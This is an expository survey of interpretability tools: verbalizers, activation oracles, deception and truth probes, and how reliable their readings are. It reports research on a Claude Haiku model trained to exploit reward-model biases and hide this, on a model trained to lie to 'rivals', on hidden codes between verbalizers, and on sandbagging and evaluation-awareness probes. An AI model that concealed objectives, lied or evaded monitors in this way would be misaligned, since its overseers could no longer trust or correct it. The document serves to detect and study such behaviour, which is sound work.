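The verbalizer and reconstructor might also develop a private code that a human reader would miss. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for one by paraphrasing descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. FVE fell only slightly each time, and the drop did not grow during training. Denamganaï likewise found that a rewrite by an uninvolved model lost only 2.1% of the distance to a description of another activation. These results are evidence against codes that depend on exact wording or order, but the tests would not detect the soup code, because "The text mentions Tuesday" keeps its false meaning in French.

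### How much the first descriptions matter

The warm start trains the verbalizer on guesses that another model made from the text, so the verbalizer may repeat those guesses in its later descriptions. An independent study on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, tested this by training NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B with altered guesses. When every guess ended with the statement that Carthage must be destroyed, reinforcement learning removed the sentence from all descriptions in fewer than 100 steps. When the guesses instead had a love of Carthage woven into them, 9% of descriptions still mentioned Carthage after 100 steps and 0.6% after 200. The statements took up space without helping the reconstructor, so training favored removing them.

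Training did far less to remove false statements about the text. For another NLA's warm start, the researchers asked Claude for guesses that were related to the text but false, and they compared this NLA with one that had the usual warm start.

| Guesses used for the warm start | FVE before reinforcement learning | FVE after | True claims before | True claims after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
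| Deliberately false | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The two NLAs ended with almost the same FVE, although one made about eleven times as many true claims as the other. This may be partly because even the false guesses usually quoted the text's last word correctly. An NLA trained only on the part of each guess about the last token reached an FVE of 0.67, so a few correct words may account for most of the FVE.

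This was a small model with a fifth of the usual training documents, and its NLA produced far fewer true claims than the one for Opus 4.6. Studies also disagree about whether training makes confabulation worse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly constant, whereas Chen found that unsupported details increased, as they did in the Qwen study with the usual warm start. Researchers would therefore have to measure the confabulation rate for each NLA.

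One proposal from the informal test on Qwen 3.6 27B is to include in the reward the share of names and numbers in a description that appear in the source text. Over 800 further training steps with this reward, the share rose from 0.124 to 0.417, while FVE went from 0.413 to 0.419. On this one model, true details could replace false ones without making the reconstruction worse.

But the change rewards the verbalizer for copying from the input, which the researcher already has. It also applies only to claims that a text search can confirm. A claim such as "the model suspects a trap" contains no name or number to look up, and readers may be more likely to believe a false claim of this kind if the verbalizer gets names right.

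### An audit in which the verbalizer may have known the answer

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether NLAs can help uncover a hidden objective. They audited a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had been trained on synthetic documents about a fictional Oxford study. The study listed 52 biases of reward models, the models that score answers during training. Developers then trained the Haiku model to exploit 47 of these biases and conceal this. For example, it put chocolate in recipes.

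An automated auditor based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 questioned this model and could use various tools. It succeeded if it discovered that the model knew it was exploiting documented biases. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that auditors with NLAs succeeded 12% to 15% of the time without access to the model's training data, while those without NLAs succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

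The NLA's own training texts didn't mention the Oxford study, but its verbalizer started from the audited model's weights, so it could have learned about the study from the same documents as that model. Some descriptions named the study even when the prompt was a general question about hidden goals. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the starting weights carried this knowledge, and they interpret the result as training drawing out what the audited model knows.

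This matches the case where Li and colleagues found that a verbalizer reports facts it has learned itself, regardless of what the target has learned. A recipe with an odd ingredient might be enough to make the verbalizer mention the study, even if the target's activation represented only the chocolate.

Some evidence suggests that the activations contributed to the descriptions. NLAs trained on a layer just before the middle of the model mentioned reward models, while NLAs trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through named individual biases but not reward models. This agrees with earlier research that found a feature for reward-model bias at the earlier layer. If the verbalizer had only been recalling its training, the layer should have mattered less. But the NLAs for the two layers were trained separately, which could also have produced the difference.

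Two further runs would help to separate the explanations. In the first, a verbalizer that started from the ordinary Haiku 3.5 would read the audited model's activations. If it still mentioned the study, the information must have come from the activations. This run looks feasible, because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found informally that NLAs transfer well between versions of a model. In the second, the audited model's verbalizer would read activations from the ordinary Haiku 3.5, and any mention of the study would have to come from the verbalizer.

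Whether a description comes from the activations or from the verbalizer's own memory matters more for some uses than for others. An auditor who only wants to know whether the model has learned about the biases can use a description from either source, because the verbalizer inherited its knowledge from the model under audit. But a researcher who claims that the model was thinking about reward models while it wrote a recipe needs to rule out the verbalizer's memory as the source.

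### Answers that change with the question

Activation oracles are also less reliable because their scores depend on how a question is worded. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained several and found that simple changes in wording moved scores by about 10 points in either direction. In a test on models that deliberately give a poor answer for safety reasons, asking why the assistant answered as it did gave a different score from asking whether it had done so out of ethical concern. An 8-point difference between two target models on such a test could disappear or reverse with another wording, so researchers should average over several wordings and report the spread.

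The second question also suggests its own answer. An oracle asked about ethical concern can produce a plausible story around it, whereas an NLA gets no such hint. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore give more weight to an NLA's unprompted statements. On one test, some of their oracles with long PastLens training had the opposite fault of ignoring the question and attempting to reproduce the preceding text. The researchers caution that their training recipe was minimal and used a single narrow set of questions, which probably made both problems worse.

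Anthropic's interpretability team uses such tools despite these weaknesses. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so monitoring the written reasoning may catch less misbehavior than before. The team therefore considers it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations. In May 2026, Anthropic said that NLAs were too expensive for large-scale monitoring during training, and that it tries to confirm NLA results with independent methods before fully trusting them.

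### The minimum controls for a verbalizer

Researchers should run a text-only baseline first because it takes few resources. They give the same language model the text up to the token being examined, ask the same question, and allow enough tokens for a full answer. For an NLA, the baseline is a description that another model writes from the text alone. Researchers can pass this description to the reconstructor and compare the reconstruction with the one from the verbalizer's description. In one informal test, the two were reportedly about equally good.

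To test for mismatched knowledge, the researcher fine-tunes the target model on invented facts and leaves the verbalizer unchanged, then does the reverse. The researcher should also train a probe on the activations to check that they carry the facts. Where fine-tuning takes too much compute, Li and colleagues suggest using inputs on which the two models already give different answers. If the verbalizer's answer moves toward the target's when it receives the target's activations, it is probably reading them.

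The last control replaces the activation with one from another transcript, or with a random vector of the same length, and keeps everything else the same. Denamganaï's 320 wins out of 320 show that an unrelated transcript makes this too easy. If the claim is that the user is a nurse, the replacement should come from a similar conversation in which the user is a hospital patient. Suppose an oracle gives these results on 50 transcripts whose users are nurses:

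| What the model receives with the question | Answers that the user is a nurse |
|---|---|
| The transcript's own activation | 41 |
| The text and no activation | 38 |
| An activation from a patient's transcript | 17 |
| A random vector | 6 |

The swap shows that the oracle's answer depends on the activation, because the number of correct answers drops from 41 to 17. It doesn't show how much the activation adds to what an ordinary reader could infer from the text. The text alone gives 38, so the activation adds at most three correct answers.

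Reconstruction scores need a similar correction. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) compares reconstructions with mismatched activations and uses the average cosine similarity as a floor:

corrected score = (cosine with the right activation − floor) / (1 − floor).

If the reconstruction has a similarity of 0.85 with its own activation and 0.60 with mismatched ones, the corrected score is (0.85 − 0.60)/(1 − 0.60), or about 0.63. When the mismatched activations come from unrelated texts, this correction mostly removes what all activations have in common. Using activations from texts on the same topic brings the score closer to measuring whether the description captures more than that topic.

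## Measuring how much a reading depends on how the tool was built

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording a question could move an activation oracle's score by about 10 points. Probes and difference-of-means directions depend on wording too, but at an earlier stage, when a researcher writes the prompts that define the concept. If another reasonable set of prompts would have given a different reading, the reading partly reflects the researcher's choice of prompts.

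*Measurement versus prediction in the construction of patient-reported outcome questionnaires* (Smits, van der Ark and Conijn, 2017) explains why this dependence limits validity. It writes an observed score as X = T + E, where T is the average over many imagined repetitions of the measurement and E is the error in this one. Reliability is the share of the variance of X that comes from T. Because the error is unrelated to anything else, the score cannot correlate with another variable more strongly than it correlates with T, and that correlation is the square root of the reliability. If only a quarter of the variance in a probe's scores would survive rebuilding the probe from new prompts, the scores can't correlate above √0.25 = 0.5 with anything, including the concept they are supposed to measure. Psychologists can correct correlations for unreliability, but they must first decide which choices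 count as repetitions of the same measurement.

### Which choices matter most

The main choices in building a probe are the wording of the prompts, the items (the texts or questions inside the prompts), the layer, the method of pooling token activations into one, and the random seed. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) varied most of these in 2,000 deception probes on Gemma 2 9B. Each probe learned to tell whether a factual statement followed a system prompt asking for honesty or one asking for deception. They measured each probe's AUROC on separate deception datasets and repeated the analysis on Llama 3.3 70B. The table gives the percentage of the variance in AUROC that each choice explained.

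| Choice | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Pair of system prompts | 70.6 | 71.0 |
| Layer | 2.7 | 5.8 |
| Set of factual statements | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| Tokens averaged | 0.6 | 0.3 |

The shares depend on how widely the researchers varied each choice. On Gemma they tried only three layers, from about the middle of the model to three-quarters of the way through, while their prompt pairs ranged from white lies to forgery. Testing a wider range of layers could have increased the share due to layer. Still, the prompts have a large effect in absolute terms. One test used questions on which a model lies under pressure about facts it knows. A probe built from the usual prompts, which tell the model to pretend to be an honest or a deceptive person, had an AUROC of 0.374 on this test, worse than guessing. A probe built from prompts about lying under pressure reached 0.697, although Natarajan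 and colleagues picked that probe after seeing the results.

The random seed affects some tools much more than others. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports that the standard deviation of probe AUROC across seeds was below 0.02 in 10 of 11 models, but reached about 0.20 for two models when the probes were applied to a different dataset. Sparse autoencoders are more sensitive to the seed. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), 91.8% of features in a dictionary of 512 had a match in a dictionary trained with another seed, compared with 54.5% for a dictionary of 32,768. A difference-of-means direction has no training seed, so it varies mainly with the prompts and the items.

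### Splitting the variance of a score

Some years after his article with Meehl, Cronbach and other colleagues developed generalizability theory, which replaces the single error term E with a separate term for each choice. *Beyond classical metrics* (Rocha, Holbrook and colleagues, 2026) is a tutorial on the theory that uses measurements such as brain waves and heart rate. The researcher specifies the objects to compare, which are people in the tutorial's examples and would be language models here. Each choice that could have been made differently is a facet. The researcher measures every object under several conditions of each facet, estimates how much variance each source contributes, and then calculates how reliable a smaller or larger design would be.

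The method depends on separating main effects from interactions. Suppose one wording gives model A a score of 0.20 and model B a score of 0.10. If a second wording gives them 0.30 and 0.20, both scores rise by the same amount. This is a main effect of wording, and it doesn't affect the comparison. If the second wording instead gives them 0.10 and 0.20, the ranking reverses. This is an interaction between model and wording, and it counts as error when comparing models.

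For a design in which every model meets every wording and every item, the generalizability coefficient is

Eρ²(k, n) = σ²_m / (σ²_m + σ²_mw/k + σ²_mi/n + σ²_res/kn).

- σ²_m is the variance between models after averaging over wordings and items.
- σ²_mw is the variance from the interaction of model and wording, which is how far different wordings change the differences between models.
- σ²_mi is the same for models and items.
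- σ²_res is what remains, including the three-way interaction and random noise.
- k is the number of wordings and n the number of items, or of blocks of items, over which the researcher averages.

The generalizability coefficient Eρ² is 1 if a new draw of wordings and items would preserve the differences between models exactly, and 0 if it would preserve none of them. A researcher who cares about a model's absolute score, not only its standing among other models, needs the dependability coefficient Φ. Its denominator also includes the main effects of wording and items, so Φ is never higher than Eρ².

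Most probe studies use only one wording, so they can't estimate the model-by-wording variance, σ²_mw. Rocha and colleagues call such a choice a hidden facet. Its interaction with the models is mistaken for real differences between them, which inflates the reliability estimate.

### The same task in 36 framings

Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, applied this theory to evaluation awareness. Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) had reported that a score for evaluation awareness rises with model size, and Manek (2026) had reported the opposite trend. Both used a difference of means between prompts that signal an evaluation and prompts that don't.

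Noël wrote six framings that present a task as an evaluation and six that present it as ordinary use, then computed one direction from each of the 36 pairs. The task text was identical to the byte, so only the framings could make the directions differ. Noël then used each direction to separate test questions from real user requests among 400 other items. A model's score is the largest |AUROC − 0.5| at any layer. The formula ignores which way the direction points, so a score of 0.2 means an AUROC of 0.7 or 0.3.

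The table shows the scores of four Qwen2.5 models when one evaluation framing, which describes a trial under live human supervision, is paired with three different deployment framings.

| Deployment framing | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with log of size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent partway through a user's job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| Model behind a production service | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
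| Private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

A researcher who chose the agent framing would report that larger models are more aware of being tested, while one who chose the chat framing would report that they are less aware. Across all 36 pairs, the correlations ranged from −0.99 to +0.94, with 21 positive and 15 negative. Both published correlations fall within this range.

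With only four models, such correlations could be noise, and Noël calculates that noise alone would often produce this mixture of signs. As a better test, Noël checked whether each framing pair gives the same trend on new items by splitting the 400 items into halves many times and computing the pair's slope on both. The slopes correlated at 0.78, or 0.87 after adjustment for the halves' smaller size. The trend is therefore a repeatable result of the framing pair for these four models, though adding a fifth could change it.

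Differences between models accounted for 0.8% of the variance in the score. The framing pairs barely agreed on how to rank the four models. Kendall's W, which is 0 for no agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.066. The generalizability coefficient for a study with one framing pair was 0.018, and Φ was 0.014. By the square-root rule, a score from one framing pair can be expected to correlate at no more than √0.018, or about 0.13, with any stable property of the models. The correlation of +0.94 with size is consistent with this limit because the limit applies to the average over framing pairs, where positive and negative correlations largely cancel.

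### Why more items don't help

Noël reports that the coefficient would rise from 0.018 to only 0.021 with unlimited items, but to 0.541 with unlimited wordings, and that σ²_mw is 13.4 times σ²_mi. These figures are enough to recover the variance components, assuming the 0.541 is for the four item blocks that Noël used. With σ²_m set to 1, σ²_mw is about 45.6, σ²_mi about 3.4 and σ²_res about 33. The formula then gives these results.

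| Wordings (k) | Item blocks (n) | Denominator | Eρ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 + 45.6 + 3.4 + 33 = 83.0 | 0.012 |
| 1 | 4 | 1 + 45.6 + 0.85 + 8.25 = 55.7 | 0.018 |
| 1 | Unlimited | 1 + 45.6 = 46.6 | 0.021 |
| 10 | 4 | 1 + 4.56 + 0.85 + 0.83 = 7.2 | 0.138 |
| Unlimited | 4 | 1 + 0.85 = 1.85 | 0.541 |

With one wording, the term 45.6 stays in the denominator no matter how many items the researcher collects. Adding wordings shrinks both that term and the remainder. The number of items matters only when there are many wordings, because the last 0.85 in the denominator comes from items. Even with ten times as many items, the formula requires about 280 wordings to reach 0.80, a conventional standard.

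Noël also gives a much lower figure of about nine wordings, but this assumes that the models differ as much as the published scores suggest. Those scores span 0.102 across the four models, while Noël's span only 0.023 after averaging over framing pairs. Under either assumption, the analysis has to account for the 36 pairs being built from only six evaluation framings and six deployment framings. Treating the pairs as independent wordings raised the coefficient for the full design from 0.257 to 0.629.

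A coefficient this low can result from large errors or from models that hardly differ. Rocha and colleagues point out that even a perfect instrument has no reliability when people's true scores are all the same. The four Qwen models may be about equally aware of tests, but even then their scores could not rank them, and the errors are large regardless. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) divides the interaction variance by the sum of the interaction and model variances, and treats a value near 1 as a sign that the number describes a model paired with an instrument rather than the model itself. The corresponding ratio here is 45.6/46.6, or 0.98.

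### Directions that turn with the framing

The directions themselves also depend much more on the framing pair than on which items were used to build them. Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. Across ten models in four families, directions built from the same framing pair but different halves of the items had a cosine of 0.9995, while directions from different framing pairs had a cosine of 0.375, an angle of about 68 degrees. Of the variance in direction, 27.3% was common to all framing pairs, 39.9% was specific to the evaluation framing and 31.5% was specific to the deployment framing. The common component could be evaluation awareness or anything else the framings share, but any single direction is mostly specific to its own framings.

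The framing text dominates even without averaging over all tokens, which would include its own. When Noël used only the last token, the cosine between framing pairs was 0.352, slightly lower than with averaging. The near-perfect agreement between item halves is less general, because it depends on wrapping every item in the same text. In Manek's released contrast sets, where the wording varies from item to item, a direction from one item had a cosine of only 0.138 with the direction from the full set, compared with 0.9925 in Noël's design.

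Choices that papers leave out can matter even more than the prompts. To reproduce the published scores, Noël had to decide which layers to search, whether to drop the start-of-text marker and whitespace-only tokens, whether to shorten long prompts, and how to encode line breaks. Noël wrote 12 versions of the procedure, all consistent with the published descriptions. These choices explained 27.5% of the variance, more than any other single source. A change in how a file stored line breaks once reversed the sign of a main result. When Noël resampled the items, the best layer typically moved across 26% of the model's depth, so a claim about where awareness peaks needs the whole distribution of best layers.

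### A control for directions that nobody trains

Hewitt and Liang's control tasks measure how much a probe can memorize. Memorization is not the concern with a difference-of-means direction, but such a direction can still score well for reasons unrelated to the concept. In Noël's scoring set, word counts alone separate the two classes with an AUROC of 0.993, because the test questions contain words like "choice" and the real requests contain words like "write". Almost any direction related to format will pick up some of this difference, and choosing the best-scoring of several dozen layers raises the score further.

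Noël therefore built content-free directions. Manek's contrast set has 204 questions, each in two versions that differ only in the answer letter. If aᵢ and bᵢ are the activations for the two versions of question i, the real direction is the average of aᵢ − bᵢ. The control gives each difference a random sign sᵢ of +1 or −1:

d(s) = (1/n) Σ sᵢ(aᵢ − bᵢ).

Suppose two questions have differences of (3, 1) and (3, −1). Their average is (3, 0), which keeps what they share. If the second sign is flipped, the average is (0, 1), so the shared part cancels and only what differs between them remains. The rest of the procedure stays the same, so the score of d(s) shows how much the scoring set and the search over layers contribute by themselves. Repeating this with many random signs gives an average and a spread for that score.

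Content-free directions reached 70% to 116% of Manek's published scores across four Qwen2.5 models and two prompt formats. For the 7B model, the published score was 0.190, below the content-free averages of 0.220 and 0.203. Noël required a score to exceed the content-free average by two standard deviations. One model passed with one format, and two others passed with the other format. Manek's released code contains both formats but doesn't specify which one produced the published scores.

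These results show that most of each score would have appeared anyway, though the directions may still contain some information about evaluation. Chaudhary and colleagues' trend held up better, with its correlation falling only from 0.600 to 0.561 after Noël subtracted the gain from choosing the best layer. But this correction is weaker because Noël did not build content-free directions for their 15 models.

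Subtracting the content-free score can also make a measure more reliable without making it more valid. When Noël did this on seven models, the coefficient rose from 0.123 to 0.484. But two of the four Qwen2.5 models scored below the content-free level on average, so the more repeatable score partly reflected how far each model's direction fell short of an arbitrary one.

### How far the result extends

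Noël's main coefficients come from four small models of one family, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, so the estimate of variance between models has three degrees of freedom. Noël later repeated the design on six Qwen3 models and four OLMo-2 models, the largest with 32 billion parameters. The interaction of model and wording exceeded the interaction of model and items in both families, and both signs of the size trend appeared again. The magnitudes changed a great deal, however. On OLMo-2, the model accounted for 13.1% of the variance and the coefficient was 0.263, so the figure of 0.018 is specific to the Qwen2.5 models. None of the models approaches the size of current frontier systems, but Natarajan and colleagues' result on a 70-billion-parameter model suggests that sensitivity to prompts doesn't disappear with scale.

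The 36 framing pairs were also designed rather than sampled from what researchers write. A more uniform set would produce a smaller wording component. Noël's only evidence that the set is realistic is that the two published correlations fall within its range. Noël limits the conclusion to the score and leaves open whether models represent being tested.

### Why 1,036 concepts can still be distinguishable

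*From Stories to Features* (October 2026) seems to support the opposite conclusion. Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues built difference-of-means directions in Qwen3-8B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B for 1,036 concepts, each paired with an opposite, such as warmth and coldness. They wrote a brief description of each contrast, and two language models used it to write matched stories for both sides in five languages and ten genres.

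Directions built from separate halves of the stories, with 500 stories for each side, had a median cosine of 0.994 to 0.995. With eight stories for each side, the cosine between two directions was only 0.39 to 0.47, even though they separated new stories with a median AUROC of 0.81 to 0.93. A good AUROC is therefore poor evidence that a direction is stable.

Scherbakov and colleagues then asked whether the remaining noise is small enough that neighboring concepts can still be told apart. In Qwen3-8B, for example, the direction for warmth and coldness has a cosine of 0.943 with the one for empathy and indifference. They converted cosines to distances with √(1 − cos²) and divided each concept's distance to its nearest neighbor by the distance between two estimates of the same concept. A cosine of 0.943 gives a distance of 0.333. If two estimates of warmth have a cosine of 0.995, their distance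 is 0.100 and the ratio is 3.3. After they corrected for using only half the stories in each estimate, the ratio exceeded 2.4 for every concept in all three models.

Both studies find that new items barely change a direction once there are enough of them. Noël also rewrites the texts that define the two sides of the contrast, while Scherbakov and colleagues keep the contrast fixed and treat a concept and its opposite together as the definition of a direction. They tried five prompt formats, and the resulting directions had average cosines of about 0.90 to 0.98. But any text these formats added was the same for both sides, so much of its effect canceled in the subtraction. By Scherbakov and colleagues' definition, Noël's 36 framing pairs would define 36 different concepts, so there would be no reason to expect the directions to agree.

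A researcher who claims only that a direction separates supervised trials from private chats can treat the framing as fixed and measure reliability by the agreement between item halves. Calling the same direction "evaluation awareness" extends the claim to other ways of announcing a test, so the framing becomes a source of error, and the much lower coefficient that counts it as error applies.

The concept study also has evidence that its ratio of 2.4 accounts only for variation from sampling stories. Directions for the same concept from the two story-writing models typically agree at about 0.87, lower than the 0.943 between warmth and empathy. Part of the difference between the two models' directions may be a shift that all concepts share, in which case the concepts could still be distinguishable from each other. One could test this by building the warmth direction from several descriptions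 and several opposites, then checking whether those versions are closer to each other than to the empathy direction.

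## Separating a concept from the cues that accompany it

Scherbakov and colleagues built directions for warmth and empathy that barely changed when they resampled the stories. This stability doesn't show that the directions are named correctly. Suppose a language model represents how likely people are to say a given sentence. True sentences are usually more likely than false ones, so a probe trained to separate the two could learn to read likelihood instead. The probe could pass a control task and give the same scores after retraining on new sentences, and it would measure something the model really represents, but "truth" would be the wrong name for it.

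Sentences about berries, in the botanical sense, can separate truth from likelihood. The table gives invented figures for a probe's accuracy on many sentences of each kind.

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Likely to be said | "A grape is a berry": 95% | "A strawberry is a berry": 50% |
| Unlikely to be said | "A banana is a berry": 50% | "A carrot is a berry": 95% |

A researcher who collects familiar facts and swaps words to make false statements will get mostly sentences like those about the grape and the carrot. The probe is 95% accurate on these matched sentences but only 50% accurate, no better than guessing, on the crossed sentences about strawberries and bananas. A test set with one crossed sentence in ten would hardly reveal the problem, because overall accuracy would still be 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 50% = 90.5%.

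The probe's accuracy on the crossed sentences is at chance because the probe depends equally on truth and likelihood. It classifies 95% of the grape sentences as true, 50% of the banana and strawberry sentences, and 5% of the carrot sentences. Making a sentence true raises this rate by 45 points if its likelihood stays the same, and making it likely raises the rate by the same amount if its truth stays the same. A probe that used only likelihood would classify about 5% of the crossed sentences correctly, and one that used only truth would classify about 95% correctly.

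### Two early failures of truth probes

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, showed that negation could make a truth probe fail. They trained probes on LLaMA 30B with labeled statements about animals, cities, companies and other topics. Probes not trained on scientific facts classified 82.6% of them correctly. When Levinstein and Herrmann negated some of these facts, changing "The earth orbits the sun" to "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy on the negated statements was only 40.8%. It would have been about 17% if negation had not changed the probes' classifications, so negation did change some of them, but far too few.

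Adding the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised the probes' accuracy on the negated facts to only 52.6%. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably learned a feature that correlates with truth in the training statements but not in slightly different ones.

*Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) proposed an explanation and a remedy for truth probes that fail on negated statements. Let t be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let s be +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. If the model represents both t and the product t·s, a probe trained only on affirmative statements cannot tell them apart, because s is always +1. On negated statements t·s has the opposite sign to t, so a probe that mixes the two does badly. Training on both kinds of statement separates t from t·s. The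 resulting classifier was 94% accurate on simple statements and 95% accurate on more complex lies.

Other researchers tried to find truth without labels, since human labels record what people know and not what the model knows. The best-known method is contrast-consistent search, which Burns and colleagues introduced. It turns each question into a pair of texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". After removing the average difference between "Yes" texts and "No" texts, it trains a probe p to minimize

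[p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + min{p(yes), p(no)}².

The first term requires the two probabilities to add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second discourages a probe from always returning 0.5. For example, outputs of 0.9 and 0.2 have a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while outputs of 0.5 and 0.5 have a loss of 0.25.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that this loss doesn't single out knowledge. A probe can reach a loss of exactly 0 by tracking any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it mentions an animal. That probe would return 1 and 0 for questions that mention an animal, and 0 and 1 for all others. The proof doesn't show whether training would find such a probe, so they tested that question by experiment.

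Farquhar and colleagues tested unsupervised probes on movie reviews, using the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla. When they added a random word, either "Banana" or "Shed", to the end of each prompt, the probes' accuracy on whether the review was positive fell to 50%, and many of the probes instead sorted the prompts perfectly by the added word. In a more realistic version, each prompt mentioned that Alice thought the review was positive or negative, chosen at random, and the probes predicted Alice's opinion. The activations still differed between positive and negative reviews, but less prominently. Simpler unsupervised methods behaved in much the same way, so Farquhar and colleagues concluded that all of these methods find whatever feature is most prominent. The probes did detect a real feature of the model's activations, Alice's opinion, but it was a mistake to interpret that feature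 as the model's knowledge.

### Building a crossed test

Farquhar and colleagues could expose the error because they assigned Alice's opinion at random, which made it independent of the review. Researchers can apply the same idea to a supervised probe in four steps.

1. List everything that varies with the label in the training data, starting with topic, length and format. For a truth probe, the list should also include how likely the sentence is, which answer the model itself gave, which answer its instructions call for, and what the speaker in the text would say.
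2. Cross each cue with the concept by collecting cases for all four cells, as in the berry table.
3. Train one probe, freeze its weights, layer and cutoff, and report its score in every cell separately.
4. Train a classifier that sees only the text on the same labels and test it on the same cells. If it does as well as the probe, the scores are no evidence that the probe reads anything the model has worked out. (The text-only baseline for verbalizers serves the same purpose.)

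Published failures suggest which cues to check for. *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats* (2025) found that probes trained on statements or short conversations did very poorly on longer conversations in which the lie came before the end. Adding a fixed closing instruction to think about truths and lies helped considerably, which suggests that the conversation's format contributed to the failure.

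The answer expected of a speaker can also mislead a probe. The baseline deception probe of Natarajan and colleagues flagged many harmless pieces of fiction. In another test, the model played a Boeing spokesperson assigned to protect the company's reputation, and the probe marked a truthful answer about the 737 MAX as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may respond to whether an answer suits the role, in which case it would flag an honest answer when the role calls for a lie.

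The model's own answer is harder to separate from truth, because a good model is usually right. In *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, Lu (2026) collected cases in which an answer's correctness conflicts with the model's judgment of it. Lu used these cases to estimate one direction for correctness and one for self-judgment, then tested whether each transferred between mathematics and factual recall. In all four models, the self-judgment direction transferred both ways at better than chance, while the correctness direction scored below chance every time. A probe that transfers well to a new subject may therefore be measuring the model's judgment of the answer. *Not One Belief* reports a related result for Qwen2.5-7B, in which a frozen probe's score moved with the answer the model kept during a conversation.

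### Eight lie detectors on crossed data

Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) ran the widest crossed test of existing probes in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*. They had three models answer factual questions, once as an ordinary assistant and once as a character with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They counted the character's false answers as lies because the same model gave the correct answer as an assistant.

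In this dataset, a classifier that read only the system prompt would be right every time, since every false answer follows a character prompt and every true one follows the assistant prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues therefore also placed both answers after the same character prompt. In three further tests, they made truth run against one cue at a time:

- Likelihood: the prompt contains wrongly answered examples and a scoring rule that rewards wrong answers, which makes the false answer the likelier one.
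- Character's belief: the character privately believes something false, such as that 7 × 6 = 13, but has no instruction to say so.
- Compliance: the model must give its answer to 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the choice is between "(13)" and "[11]".

These three tests contain only crossed cases, like the strawberry and the banana, so an AUROC near 1 means the probe follows truth and one near 0 means it follows the cue. The table gives AUROCs on Llama 3.3 70B for four of the eight earlier probes and one new probe.

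| Training data | Different prompts | Same character prompt | Likelihood | Character's belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Truthful and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
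| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The four earlier probes look about equally good when they use different prompts, but under a shared prompt their scores range from 0.328 to 0.901, and all four fail the compliance test. The only earlier probe that scored above 0.5 on compliance ranked answers in the wrong order on several of the other tests.

The new probe was trained on simple facts, negated facts, and questions where the system prompt calls for the wrong answer. Its perfect scores on likelihood and compliance are unsurprising, because its training data separated these cues from truth. Its score of 0.976 on characters is better evidence, because its training data included none of them. But passing a set of tests doesn't rule out the influence of cues they don't cover. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on all three cue tests but only 0.171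 under a shared character prompt, so at least one other cue must affect it.

A probe may also score low under a character prompt because it follows the character's beliefs, which the model may well represent, so a low score is not always a failure to read the model. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) found that a direction separating what people of a historical era believed from what they considered false is nearly orthogonal to the direction of its truth probe. A model could therefore represent both at once, and researchers have to decide which of the two "belief" refers to before scoring a probe against it. The paper also cautions that its truth probe may track coherence or likelihood instead of belief.

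### When two labels are the same label

In some training sets, the concept and the cue always vary together. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, calls this perfect aliasing and studies it in a small game. The system prompt gives the model a secret bit, and a user asks for it. The model should give the true bit if the user is an ally and the opposite bit if the user is a rival.

Jayabahu trained Gemma 2 9B with rewards until it lied to rivals every time. In conversations with allies, the true bit and the prescribed answer are the same, so training a probe on either label produces the same probe. With rivals, the two labels are opposites, so the probe's AUROCs for them must add up to 1. At the final layer, this probe had an AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit with rivals, and therefore 0.994 for the prescribed answer.

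A probe trained on both allies and rivals scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the model had not hidden or lost the truth, even though the first probe's label and its score of 0.006 might suggest that. The second probe had about twice as many examples, and Jayabahu did not run a comparison with equal numbers, so the gain may not come entirely from separating the labels. Because the model never made a mistake with rivals, the results also don't show whether the first probe followed the prescribed answer or the one the model was about to give.

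Aliasing doesn't determine which property a probe will pick up. In two other models that gave rivals the same answer regardless of the bit, probes trained on allies predicted the true bit with AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.969. The game also doesn't explain every score below chance. A deception probe from Natarajan and colleagues also scored below chance, but Jayabahu did not test whether aliasing caused it.

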